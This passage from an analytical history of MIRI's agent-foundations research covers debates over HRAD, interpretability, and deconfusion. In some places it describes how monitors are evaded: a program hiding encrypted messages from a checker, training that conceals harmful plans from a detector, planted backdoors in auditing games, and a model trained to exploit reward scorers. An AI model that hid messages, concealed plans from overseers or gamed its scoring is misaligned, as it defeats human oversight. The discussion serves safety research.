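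Dewey thought the force of this argument came from the value of basic science in avoiding unforeseen problems. Unlike Taylor's five steps, it does not depend on learned parts developing their own goals. Dewey agreed that theories like AIXI were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of an advanced system that made them confident in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

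If HRAD reached high maturity and relatively little other alignment research were done, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems by the time anyone could build advanced AI. Allowing for a reasonable amount of other research, he lowered the estimate to about 10%, which he said was the figure that mattered for decisions.

Both figures assume that HRAD matures, so the chance that the whole project succeeds is lower. Someone who accepted the 10% and gave HRAD a 30% chance of maturing in time would put the project's chance of success at 3%. The figures also already include some deference to MIRI, because Dewey thought it would be wrong to give as little as 1% to the possibility that its researchers were closer to the truth than he was. Raising his 10% because MIRI disagrees with it would count that disagreement twice.

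### His reasons

Dewey described the aim of HRAD as a complete set of axioms for each aspect of reasoning. He had found no case of anyone using such a set to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were the closest examples. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

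Dewey thought practical approximations might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. For instance, it may be possible to describe a neural network that predicts its future inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor without learning anything about how the network works or might fail. He allowed that people might not have tried hard enough, and said that attempts to apply such theories, which could be made without a superhuman machine, were the most likely thing to change his mind.

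Few AI researchers strongly advocated HRAD, and Dewey took this as evidence against it. MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual way, which could have put people off, but researchers had taken up other MIRI topics, such as value specification and corrigibility, despite the same obstacles. As a counterexample, Dewey acknowledged that MIRI's decision theory had few supporters among philosophers, even though those who had seriously examined it thought it a significant advance. He blamed social barriers in that case because he had good evidence that the work was sound, but he had no such evidence for HRAD as AI research.

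His third reason was that Christiano's approach looked better. Christiano wanted to train AI systems directly on human reasoning, by having them imitate people's demonstrations or reason in ways that people approve of. For example, if developers rewarded a hospital's AI whenever costs fell, it might find a harmful way to lower them. Under Christiano's approach, they would instead train it on how people think about the problem, including when they reject a plan because it would hurt patients. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Dewey also wanted systems to notice when a situation was unfamiliar and consult people before acting.

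Christiano did not think the imitation had to be perfect. He argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a large crater of behaviour that is good enough, such as asking the user what to do. "We just need to land in the crater," he wrote, because a system that started there would eventually reach the right behaviour. Soares had used nearly the opposite image in 2016, describing the designs that people could align as a small target in an enormous space.

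Christiano's and Soares's images are compatible, because Christiano was talking about errors in a system's understanding of what people want, while Soares was talking about errors in its design. Christiano made an exception for developers who got the underlying framework wrong, which was the mistake Soares feared.

Dewey's argument for this approach was also conditional on people becoming confident that the system was learning to reason in approved ways. A system might learn to produce reasoning that people approve of while basing its decisions on something else. Dewey recognised that nobody yet knew how to make machine learning reliable enough for high confidence, but said the same would be true of any approach that relied on learning what people want. MIRI's agenda relied on this too, in its work on value learning.

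In the headings of his post, he gave rough figures, with question marks, of a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to advanced systems and a 75% chance that other research, especially learning from human reasoning, was more promising. He would not go higher than 75%, partly because HRAD topics such as logical uncertainty might be needed to make the learned reasoning reliable.

Dewey also thought that if a lack of basic understanding exposed people to many unforeseen problems, some informative failures would probably happen before AI was powerful enough to do extreme harm. Researchers who cared about alignment could then see that they needed a better theory. But he was fairly sure that some kinds of failure would not appear early, including betrayal by a system that had behaved well while it was weak. And an early failure would help only if someone connected it to the missing theory in time.

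### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's four steps "a decent summary" but changed the third. He wrote that designers can make many mistakes that seem small but leave the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. A program that misses the marker can run on into other parts of memory, and this was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

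He did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone ran it. Any large program has trivial flaws. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work. It was also likely to produce one so obviously misaligned that its developers could easily see they should not deploy it. He thought the two most likely failures for a team that cared about safety were being unable to build advanced AI at all and having a visibly misaligned system that it could not fix in a reasonable time.

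On this account, tests would often detect the problem, and the lack of a theory would mainly prevent people from solving it. That brings Soares closer to Dewey, who also expected to see some failures in time. But Dewey thought researchers could then develop the understanding they lacked, while Soares thought that a way to direct a system's thinking at the right problems would be "particularly difficult to hack together from scratch late in development". A careful team could stop at that point, so Soares's scenario would end in catastrophe only if somebody deployed the system anyway or changed it until the visible signs disappeared.

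Soares gave less weight than Dewey to problems that nobody had foreseen. He said MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, not because he pictured a particular disaster from neglecting it. Dewey replied that this matched his impression that HRAD was not about concrete failures. Soares then named some failures that MIRI did foresee: a system might choose extreme solutions, pursue a goal that matched the intended one only while the system was weak, or have a reason to mislead its programmers. He expected HRAD to help with many of these in a general way, without a separate topic for each.

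The explanation is coherent, but a funder can't use it to tell whether a given theorem has made any of these failures less likely. Soares answered the complaint about AIXI more directly, saying that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He said the work of people like Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better precedent. Bayesian reasoning, for example, helps people justify methods in modern machine learning.

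Later that year Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a further $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a larger grant to MIRI no longer risked looking like an unusually strong endorsement. The critic who had complained of a mystical tradition lost a $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman, who had predicted a more favourable evaluation, and the money went to MIRI. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now had a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This is close to the reasoning of Dewey, who had given HRAD a low probability of success but favoured some support because few others would pay for it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019)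 records another $2,652,500 over two years.

### Is there a theory to find?

In September 2018 Richard Ngo asked whether reasoning can have a precise theory. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it, but biologists cannot do this for evolutionary fitness, although they need the concept, because an organism's fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". He doubted this view because human thinking and neural networks both seemed to him too messy to fit it, and he said these doubts were closely tied to his scepticism about MIRI's research.

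Abram Demski, by then at MIRI, thought rationality was probably closer to fitness but that this did not matter much, because the theory of evolution explains a great deal even though fitness is messy. He compared MIRI's position to telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that studying animals that have taken antidepressants is a better way to learn how the drugs work than studying fitness. He also argued that engineers can build on an idea only if it is extremely precise. A programmer adding two numbers does not think about the circuits underneath, because the addition practically always works. If a design had fifty layers, each behaving as described 99% of the time with independent faults, the whole would behave as expected only about 60% of the time.

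Demski replied that security experts do not usually need exact models of their attackers and instead look for an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Four independent assumptions at 99% would all hold about 96% of the time. This answers Shah's objection in principle, but researchers would still have to find such assumptions for a real AI system, and an imprecise theory might not supply them.

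*Something like realism about rationality* notes that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. In 2020 Ngo said it was mainly about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence tells us about the machines people worry about. He has since come to endorse something close to the realism he had criticised.

### Four cases for the research

Issa Rice, posting as riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, suggested that the two sides were often discussing different arguments. Rice and Manheim later distinguished four:

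| Case for HRAD | What it has to provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some results useful for safety | It may also speed up AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research may clarify them better, and vague theories may not help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one well-understood agent | No such theory exists, or it will not apply to real systems |
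| Prediction | A theory that predicts how any agent will behave | The same, for a harder task |

All the cases except the first make HRAD a priority over other work. Rice and Manheim found that MIRI researchers had made the second case and that one of them, Demski, had argued that the third was possible. They found nobody at MIRI making the fourth, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. Dewey may have been one of those critics, since he expected a good theory to be useful for describing existing AI systems. His objection has less force against the deconfusion case, which doesn't need a complete set of axioms.

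Rice and Manheim also combined the arguments into one logical condition. HRAD is the most important alignment research if AI safety matters, if safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and if at least one of these is true:

- an imprecise theory of rationality can help align advanced AI
- people can find a precise theory and use it for alignment
- people can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

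Most of the debate about realism concerns the three items in the list, but the requirement about machine learning applies whichever of them is true. Someone who gave that research a 75% chance of success could give the whole condition at most 25%, even if they were certain that a precise theory existed. One commenter thought the condition was too strict, because a problem can deserve priority if it is likely to be one of several things people need. The problem's importance would still depend on what other research could achieve. Dewey suspected in 2017 that he and MIRI might disagree less about whether HRAD would apply to advanced AI than about whether anything else would work.

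## Could looking inside neural networks have replaced the theory?

The most direct alternative to a theory of agency was to train a neural network in the usual way and then look inside it to see what it was doing. MIRI's researchers wrote about transparency, the degree to which people can see how a system reaches its outputs. Work on this in neural networks is now called interpretability. Yudkowsky's argument about testing did not rule out this approach, because he limited it to outward behaviour.

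The optimistic view is that people can learn to read neural networks and that this would be enough to align them. People who doubt that interpretability could replace the theory may think that nobody will ever make large networks readable, or that researchers could read a network but would not recognise a plan or a goal in it without a theory of what to look for. MIRI's writing gives some support to both doubts. After 2018 Yudkowsky added a third, that people might be able to read a dangerous plan and still not know how to build a system without one.

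### From black boxes to "too opaque"

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, a chapter that had circulated in draft since 2011, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagined a bank whose software rejects black mortgage applicants although it has no data on their race. If the software is a complicated neural network, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does this. If it is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that it uses their addresses.

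The chapter also suggested a more ambitious use of inspection, in which people who examined an AI's design might verify that it was searching for ethical solutions without knowing which ones it would find. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared this to Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well as it did, but they had good reason to expect the moves to lead towards a win. Deep Blue was an easy case, because its programmers had written the search themselves and the rules of chess define a win. With a trained network, somebody would first have to find the search and work out which outcomes it selects for.

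Luke Muehlhauser was more hopeful about opaque systems in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). He summarised a common view that many of AI's most useful methods were among the hardest to understand. This suggested investing heavily in both transparent methods and ways to make opaque ones more transparent. For example, researchers had already tried extracting rules from neural networks and looking for the inputs that most strongly activated a node.

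Muehlhauser was not sure that a system's type determines how easy it is to understand. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but he asked whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. He also pointed out that a complete computer simulation of a human brain would at first be mostly a black box, even though researchers could look up every bit of it. Similarly, a neural network's developers can read every number in it and still not know what the numbers do.

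In MIRI's 2015 account of its approach, Soares wrote that many AI researchers were working on transparency tools for neural networks. He presented researchers' poor understanding of these networks as a problem the field was correcting over time. This fits MIRI's policy of leaving problems to others who were already solving them. He also wrote that MIRI aimed to have the tools to "inspect and analyze" smarter-than-human search processes before anyone deployed them.

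His diamond example required another kind of inspection, in which the agent itself has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world. The agent would not gain that ability just because researchers could read its network with months of effort. But if they had a reliable method for finding carbon in the model, they might be able to build it into the agent, so progress on one kind of inspection could help with the other.

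MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda focused more on existing tools, such as methods that estimate how much each input influenced a decision. Taylor and colleagues called more transparent systems "a good first step" towards human oversight. They added that nobody had yet dealt with the possibility that a highly capable system might manipulate or get around its supervisors.

They used cat pictures to show that a supervisor can fail even if it is more intelligent than the system it supervises. One program draws the cats, and a second checks that the first is not hiding messages to a third in the least significant bits of the image, which should look random. If the first program encrypts its message with the third program's public key, the message also looks random, and the checker cannot detect it without the private key. This is a good argument for looking inside, because the message has to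 exist somewhere in the first program before encryption, and a checker that could read that program's internals might find it there.

In early 2017 Jessica Taylor listed neural network transparency as a research topic for people who hoped the designed part of an AI system would stay in control. She did not list it under MIRI's own approach, the search for a simple core of good reasoning. Soares's "transparent boxes" were systems that people would design to be understood, not finished systems that they would take apart.

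The most pessimistic statement of the period came in November 2018, when Nate Soares wrote that even after major progress in making current systems more robust, an advanced AI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice". MIRI was by then looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. Soares seems to have expected large networks to stay unreadable, at least for as long as it mattered. But he was comparing MIRI's work with research on robustness, and did not say what major progress in interpretability would achieve. None of these texts argues that reading a large network is impossible in principle.

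### A component that counts parcels

Suppose a neural network runs a warehouse, and researchers find a component whose activity closely matches the number of parcels that will leave on time the next day. They have learned that the network contains this information, but the network may not use it, because training can leave behind information that doesn't affect a network's behavior.

To conclude that the network is planning, the researchers would need to know more about how the component affects its choices, and whether the component's value depends on what the network might do next. If the component predicts the same total for tomorrow whichever option is being considered, it is only forecasting. If it takes one value for "hire a second van" and another for "wait", and the network tends to choose the option with the higher value, the network is comparing consequences. The researchers could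 change the component's value and see whether the network then acts differently. It would be convincing if they raised the value for a bad option and the network chose it.

Leela's chess network, whose last layers sometimes overruled the move that its look-ahead had found, shows why the last step matters.

They would still not know what the plan was for. Say that in the training data the number of parcels leaving the warehouse always equals the number of scans at the exit. The researchers then invent a situation in which the two differ:

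| Option | Parcels leaving | Scans at the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Load the vans normally | 90 | 90 |
| Load fewer and scan each parcel twice | 60 | 120 |

If the component reads 120 for the second option, it tracks scans. If the network also chooses that option, its goal is closer to scans than to parcels. But the network might pursue scans only as a means to something else, such as a manager's approval, which usually rises with them. To check, the researchers would have to vary approval while keeping scans constant, then do the same for any other goal they could think of.

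These experiments need some idea of what a search is, for which the definition Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019 would do, but they need no theorem about decisions or logical uncertainty. Showing that a network has *no* harmful plan is much harder. Finding one component can be enough to reveal a plan, but to rule plans out, researchers would need to know every form a plan could take and check for all of them. Some networks might also choose well without representing their options separately, which would leave no obvious comparison between options to find. A theory of what all capable planners have in common would be most useful for ruling plans out.

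Yudkowsky came close to this argument in September 2021, in the chat session *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, suggested allowing AI systems to run only with a mathematical proof that they would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" Mathematicians can prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's multiplications, but such a proof does not show what the network is trying to do. He thought the difficulty would remain even if machine learning produced more orderly representations, because they would come without explanatory comments and would match human concepts poorly.

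MIRI's theory had not supplied the missing definition either. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) reproduced an exchange in which Richard Ngo worried that Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism, or goal-directed reasoning, was too poorly defined for reliable predictions. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should instead ask how anyone knows that a real system comes close to the abstraction. Researchers examining a network would need both a definition precise enough to test and evidence that the activity they had found satisfied it.

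### Turning a network back into code

Chris Olah, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy, was much more optimistic about reading networks. Evan Hubinger described Olah's position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in November 2019, but warned that the description was his own interpretation. Olah compared interpretability to turning a compiled program back into code that people can read. He thought the code might be as long as the whole Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but that people could understand it with enough work, if necessary by inspecting every neuron.

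Olah also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, at least for a while. A weak network may lack the capacity to represent the concepts it needs, so it relies on muddled substitutes. He had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He guessed the trend would continue until about human level, after which networks would start to use concepts that were still clear but unfamiliar to people.

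Olah saw several uses for such tools. Developers could examine a network before deployment and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. They could design better systems once they understood why existing ones worked, or reward a network for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. They could also use a network as a "microscope", extracting knowledge from it without letting it act, though Olah doubted this could compete with systems that do act.

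His team at OpenAI measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

This comes closest to the view that reading networks would be enough, but Olah's claim was more limited. He guessed that the tools would work best up to roughly human level and would not stay useful far beyond it. Hubinger suggested that people with AI assistants might be able to read more advanced networks. He also noted that an audit might fail if the network was trying to deceive the tools, the case that worried MIRI most.

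### Why reading a plan might not remove it

Yudkowsky praised Olah's work but expected it to fail. In the 2021 chat he predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He thought that when advanced AI arrived, researchers could show an interesting pattern in layer 47, but not whether the system was plotting to kill them. Yet he said Olah was exceptional because his work was "on a pathway to anything important at all".

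In November 2021, MIRI (2021) said it had believed for years that research like Circuits, Olah's project to work out the mechanisms inside networks, deserved "all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it". In the same announcement, MIRI offered $1.2 million for a collection of interactive stories in which the writers recorded their thoughts at each step. It wanted to train a language model to write similar thoughts before continuing a story, and then see whether editing the thoughts changed the story sensibly. Soares had little hope for alignment plans that relied on readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether current systems could produce them. MIRI closed the project in 2024.

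In June 2022, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that better tools for looking inside neural networks would not be enough. If the tools revealed that a moderately capable system was planning to kill everyone, its developers could refuse to run it, but they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable system that had no such plan. A less careful company might run a similar system two years later.

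The developers might try to train the plan away, continuing until the tool no longer detected it. Yudkowsky warned that this would partly remove harmful thoughts and partly make them harder to detect. Suppose that half of all trained networks contain a harmful plan, and that a detector catches 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 networks, 50 harmless ones and 5 harmful ones pass. If the developers discard the other 45, a network that passed has about a 9% chance of being harmful. Suppose instead that they keep training those 45 until the detector no longer flags them, and that this removes the plan from 15 and only hides it in the other 30. All 100 networks then pass, and 35 of them are harmful.

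Throwing networks away is therefore safer than training against the detector, but it works well only if harmless networks are reasonably common. If 99 networks in 100 contained a harmful plan, about 91% of the networks that passed the same detector would still be harmful. Olah's proposal to check a network and start again if necessary is much more useful to someone who thinks training often turns out well. Yudkowsky thought it almost never would for a sufficiently powerful system.

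He also expected an advanced AI to think in alien concepts and use facts about the world that people did not know, so people who could read its plan still could not work out the consequences. Similarly, he argued that someone in the thirteenth century who saw the correct design for an air conditioner would still not understand why cold air came out.

The Deep Blue example from his chapter with Bostrom suggests a partial answer. An auditor may not have to follow every consequence of a plan if she can verify what the plan is for. To do that, she would have to find the system's goal, understand it, and be confident that she had found all of it. Understanding the goal is harder if it is also made of alien concepts.

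### What researchers could trace by the end of 2025

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the inner workings of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable approximation of parts of the model from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features affected one another.

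One of their examples was a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. This result passes part of the warehouse test, because the features represented a future word and changing them changed what the model wrote leading up to it. It is much weaker evidence about what the model was pursuing beyond the end of the line.

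Lindsey and colleagues said that their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. They could find some plans this way, but could not show that a model had no others.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a version of the auditing game in the same month. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams, all with access to the model's internals and training data, succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Interpretability tools helped, but so did searching the training data, so the result does not show that examining the network alone would have been enough. The model was also far less capable than the systems Yudkowsky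 had in mind.

Agent theory contributed little to these methods. The technique for finding features descends from sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used to study vision, and none of the work depended on MIRI's results about decision theory or logical uncertainty. But ideas from the alignment debate influenced which questions the researchers asked. Hubinger, who had helped distinguish the objective that training rewards from the one a network pursues, co-authored the auditing study. That gives some support to the case for clearer concepts, but very little to the claim that researchers needed a precise theory before they could learn anything useful from a network.

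Researchers at the leading companies disagreed about whether to aim for full understanding. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In December Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now preferred more limited methods whose usefulness they could check on practical tasks.

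Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal in the same month. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero, and had found compact, understandable circuits that performed simple tasks. Such models cost far more to train and run than ordinary ones of similar ability. They are somewhat closer to what MIRI was looking for in 2018 because Gao's team designed them to be readable, but the team still trained them by gradient descent.

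## What changed when MIRI began to speak of deconfusion?

In MIRI's November 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares gave the aim of its theoretical work a new name, "deconfusion", which he defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". By this standard, a theorem was valuable if it left people less confused, even if nobody could use it in a machine. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without this concept she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

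### Eight plus infinity

Soares's main example was infinity. At ten, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave 8 = 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out after 1700.

Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. If eight new objects are added to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new objects can be numbered 1 to 8, the old 1 becomes 9, the old 2 becomes 10, and so on. Every object gets a number and every number gets used, so the collection is the same size as before. But subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer. Removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, while removing every even number leaves infinitely many, although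 both remove equally large collections. The subtraction that led to 8 = 0 is therefore not allowed. A student can learn this without Cantor's mathematical ability, and Soares stressed that people can pass deconfusion on in this way.

Another of his examples involved no mathematics. He wrote that in 1998, serious thinkers discussing dangerous AI said things like "the economy's already superintelligent" or "we could just unplug it", but that twenty years later a 14-year-old could get past these confusions by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

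Soares thought that he and everyone else were still confused about alignment itself. People need not worry about Deep Blue taking over the world, partly because it reasons only about chess and not about the real world. But a system can reason about the real world without having the right physics, as hunter-gatherers did when they reasoned well about forests they believed were full of spirits. Soares could not say why their mistaken picture of a forest counts as a representation of reality and a chessboard does not. He thought that stating the alignment problem precisely would be a large part of solving it.

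MIRI's stated aim was to give future AI developers "an unobstructed view of the problem". It did not expect its theorems to tell them directly how to build an aligned system. Soares had told Daniel Dewey much the same in 2017, saying that HRAD would help with many failures in a general way. "Deconfusion" was therefore mostly a new name for an answer he had already given.

### Rockets without calculus

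In October 2018 MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky set in a world where people are thinking about flying to the Moon but have neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics. Beth, of the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso expects the pilot to keep the Moon in view and steer toward it.

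Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

Yudkowsky's readers know the solution. A falling ball drops about 4.9 metres in the first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. The speed needed is √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity on a planet and R is the planet's radius. The same mechanics explains the Moon's orbit and lets engineers plan a flight to the Moon.

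Beth calls the cannonball question the "tiling positions" problem, after MIRI's "tiling agents" problem. The tiling agents problem, a toy version of Vingean reflection, is to design an agent that could trust a successor of the same design, which could trust another, and so on. Her problem of "logical undiscreteness" stands for logical uncertainty, and the reader recognises it as calculus.

The dialogue shows how a toy problem can matter to engineers who will never build anything like it, but not that MIRI's toy problems matter in this way. Yudkowsky could pick the cannonball because he already knew that a short theory explains both cannonballs and rockets, and nobody knows whether such a theory exists for AI. Beth's inference is also weaker outside rocketry. People catch balls without being able to solve the equations of motion, and developers have trained neural networks to do many things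 that nobody could write a program for, even in a simplified form.

A commenter who sided with the spaceplane designers argued that they did not need the theory in advance. Once spaceplanes had reached orbit and heading straight for the Moon had failed, engineers could gather some mathematicians and work out a rough model in time for the next launch. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that basic research does not realistically work this way. He added that Yudkowsky's story described one way the world could be, and that people still had to ask whether AI was in fact like rocketry. The commenter answered that the engineers could fit a curve to the data without a complete theory of gravitation.

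Bensinger has some historical support. Alfonso believes that the Sun goes round the Earth, and in the real world 144 years passed between Copernicus's book and Newton's *Principia*, though few people were working on the problem and none of them had a deadline. Curve-fitting might still succeed if the engineers could keep trying after enough failed launches. Yudkowsky's story omits the premise that would best answer the commenter, that one failure with a superhuman AI could leave no chance to try again. Anyone who accepts that premise will want the mathematicians' help before the first launch, but waiting is reasonable for those who expect early failures to be small and informative, as Dewey mostly did.

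### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency*, the series Demski and Garrabrant published that autumn, introduces its subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same materials. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy equally well.

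Garrabrant had already sorted the agent foundations work under four very similar headings in a fundraising post by MIRI (2017). They rearrange the topics that Soares and Fallenstein had set out in 2014:

| Heading in 2018 | What it asks about Emmy | Topics from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How can she compare actions when her choice is itself a fact about the world? | Decision theory |
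| Embedded world-models | How can she model a world larger than herself? | Realistic world-models, logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | How can she trust a smarter successor, and how can it serve her? | Vingean reflection, error tolerance, value learning |
| Subsystem alignment | How can she keep her own parts from working against her? | No separate topic |

The "five-and-ten problem" shows what MIRI found confusing about decisions. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what it will get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

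The problem comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

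People take the $10, so good decisions do not require a solution to this problem. Demski and Garrabrant did not imagine future AI systems losing money in this way either. In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the closing post of the series, the narrator says he is mostly not trying to connect research problems directly to particular AI failures. He worries that researchers have "the wrong basic concepts" of agency, since those concepts work for Alexei but fail for Emmy. He also worries that developers might build powerful systems while still relying on them.

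The discussion of subsystem alignment adds an example to MIRI's case about testing. Suppose a program is meant to print 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. A tester who knows only the program's length can be certain it is safe only after watching it for longer than any faulty program of that length can run before printing its first 0. This waiting time grows faster with length than any computable function. The result concerns certainty in the worst case, so testers could still have good statistical evidence about an ordinary program. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the problem would be easy for someone who could examine the code, which supports interpretability as much as theory.

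In the 2020 revision of "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant called the research directions "largely a refactoring" of the 2014 problems and compared the work to science rather than engineering. Soares and Fallenstein had presented the 2014 problems as useful to understand for alignment, whereas Demski and Garrabrant presented theirs as an "intellectual puzzle" and said they had not tried to settle whether AI developers needed the answers. The series therefore explains clearly what MIRI wanted to understand, but it offers little support for the claim that nobody could align an AI without that understanding.

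### Experiments for the sake of theory

Alongside this work, MIRI had begun to build software. In December 2017 it hoped to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It warned donors that by "experiment" it meant that most attempts would not work. Soares explained in 2018 that the programs would let researchers test their intuitions and quickly try again. Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician.

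MIRI's most ambitious project was to find a transparent alternative to gradient descent that would apply just as widely, though it did not have to match existing methods in speed or ease of use. In other projects, MIRI looked for parts of thinking that people could make very transparent, or used software to explore deeper alignment problems than anyone had tried in software before.

MIRI's staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language in which every part of a program has a type that limits what it can take in and give out. The compiler rejects a program whose parts do not fit together. In type theory, the branch of logic behind these checks, writing a program of a certain type can amount to proving a theorem. Soares told potential recruits that the work would give them clear feedback, because they could tell whether their code passed these checks and whether they had a proof. Such feedback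 can show that an idea is incoherent, but it gives little evidence about how a trained system will behave. By 2018 MIRI was running its own experiments to improve the theory, and Soares said the new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

Readers of Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post linking to the update, raised two technical doubts. Charlie Steiner thought that anything able to recognise cats or play Go would be very complicated, whatever it was made of. He suggested small, reusable units with few connections between them. Leo Gao's team tried something similar in 2025, but kept gradient descent. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" both for finding the maximum of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. If he was right, MIRI could have cleared this up without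 any software.

### Research by default in private

MIRI also decided to keep most new results to itself unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained the risk of publishing with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and lower limit for every result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer without making them faster, so publishing a discovery like that could only help. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

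He gave more weight to the effect on the researchers. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might also make AI more capable, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. The policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty recruiting. On the forum, Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers would have less to learn from. A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, worried about spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

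One of Soares's precedents fits the policy badly. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who had good intuitions about electricity and magnetism but could not put them into equations, as James Clerk Maxwell later did. Soares argued that most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations. But Maxwell was an outsider who found the equations by reading Faraday's work. Under MIRI's policy, someone inside the institute would have had to do the work of both men, or MIRI would have had to identify an outsider who could do Maxwell's part and give that person access to its ideas.

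### A looser theory, and less to judge it by

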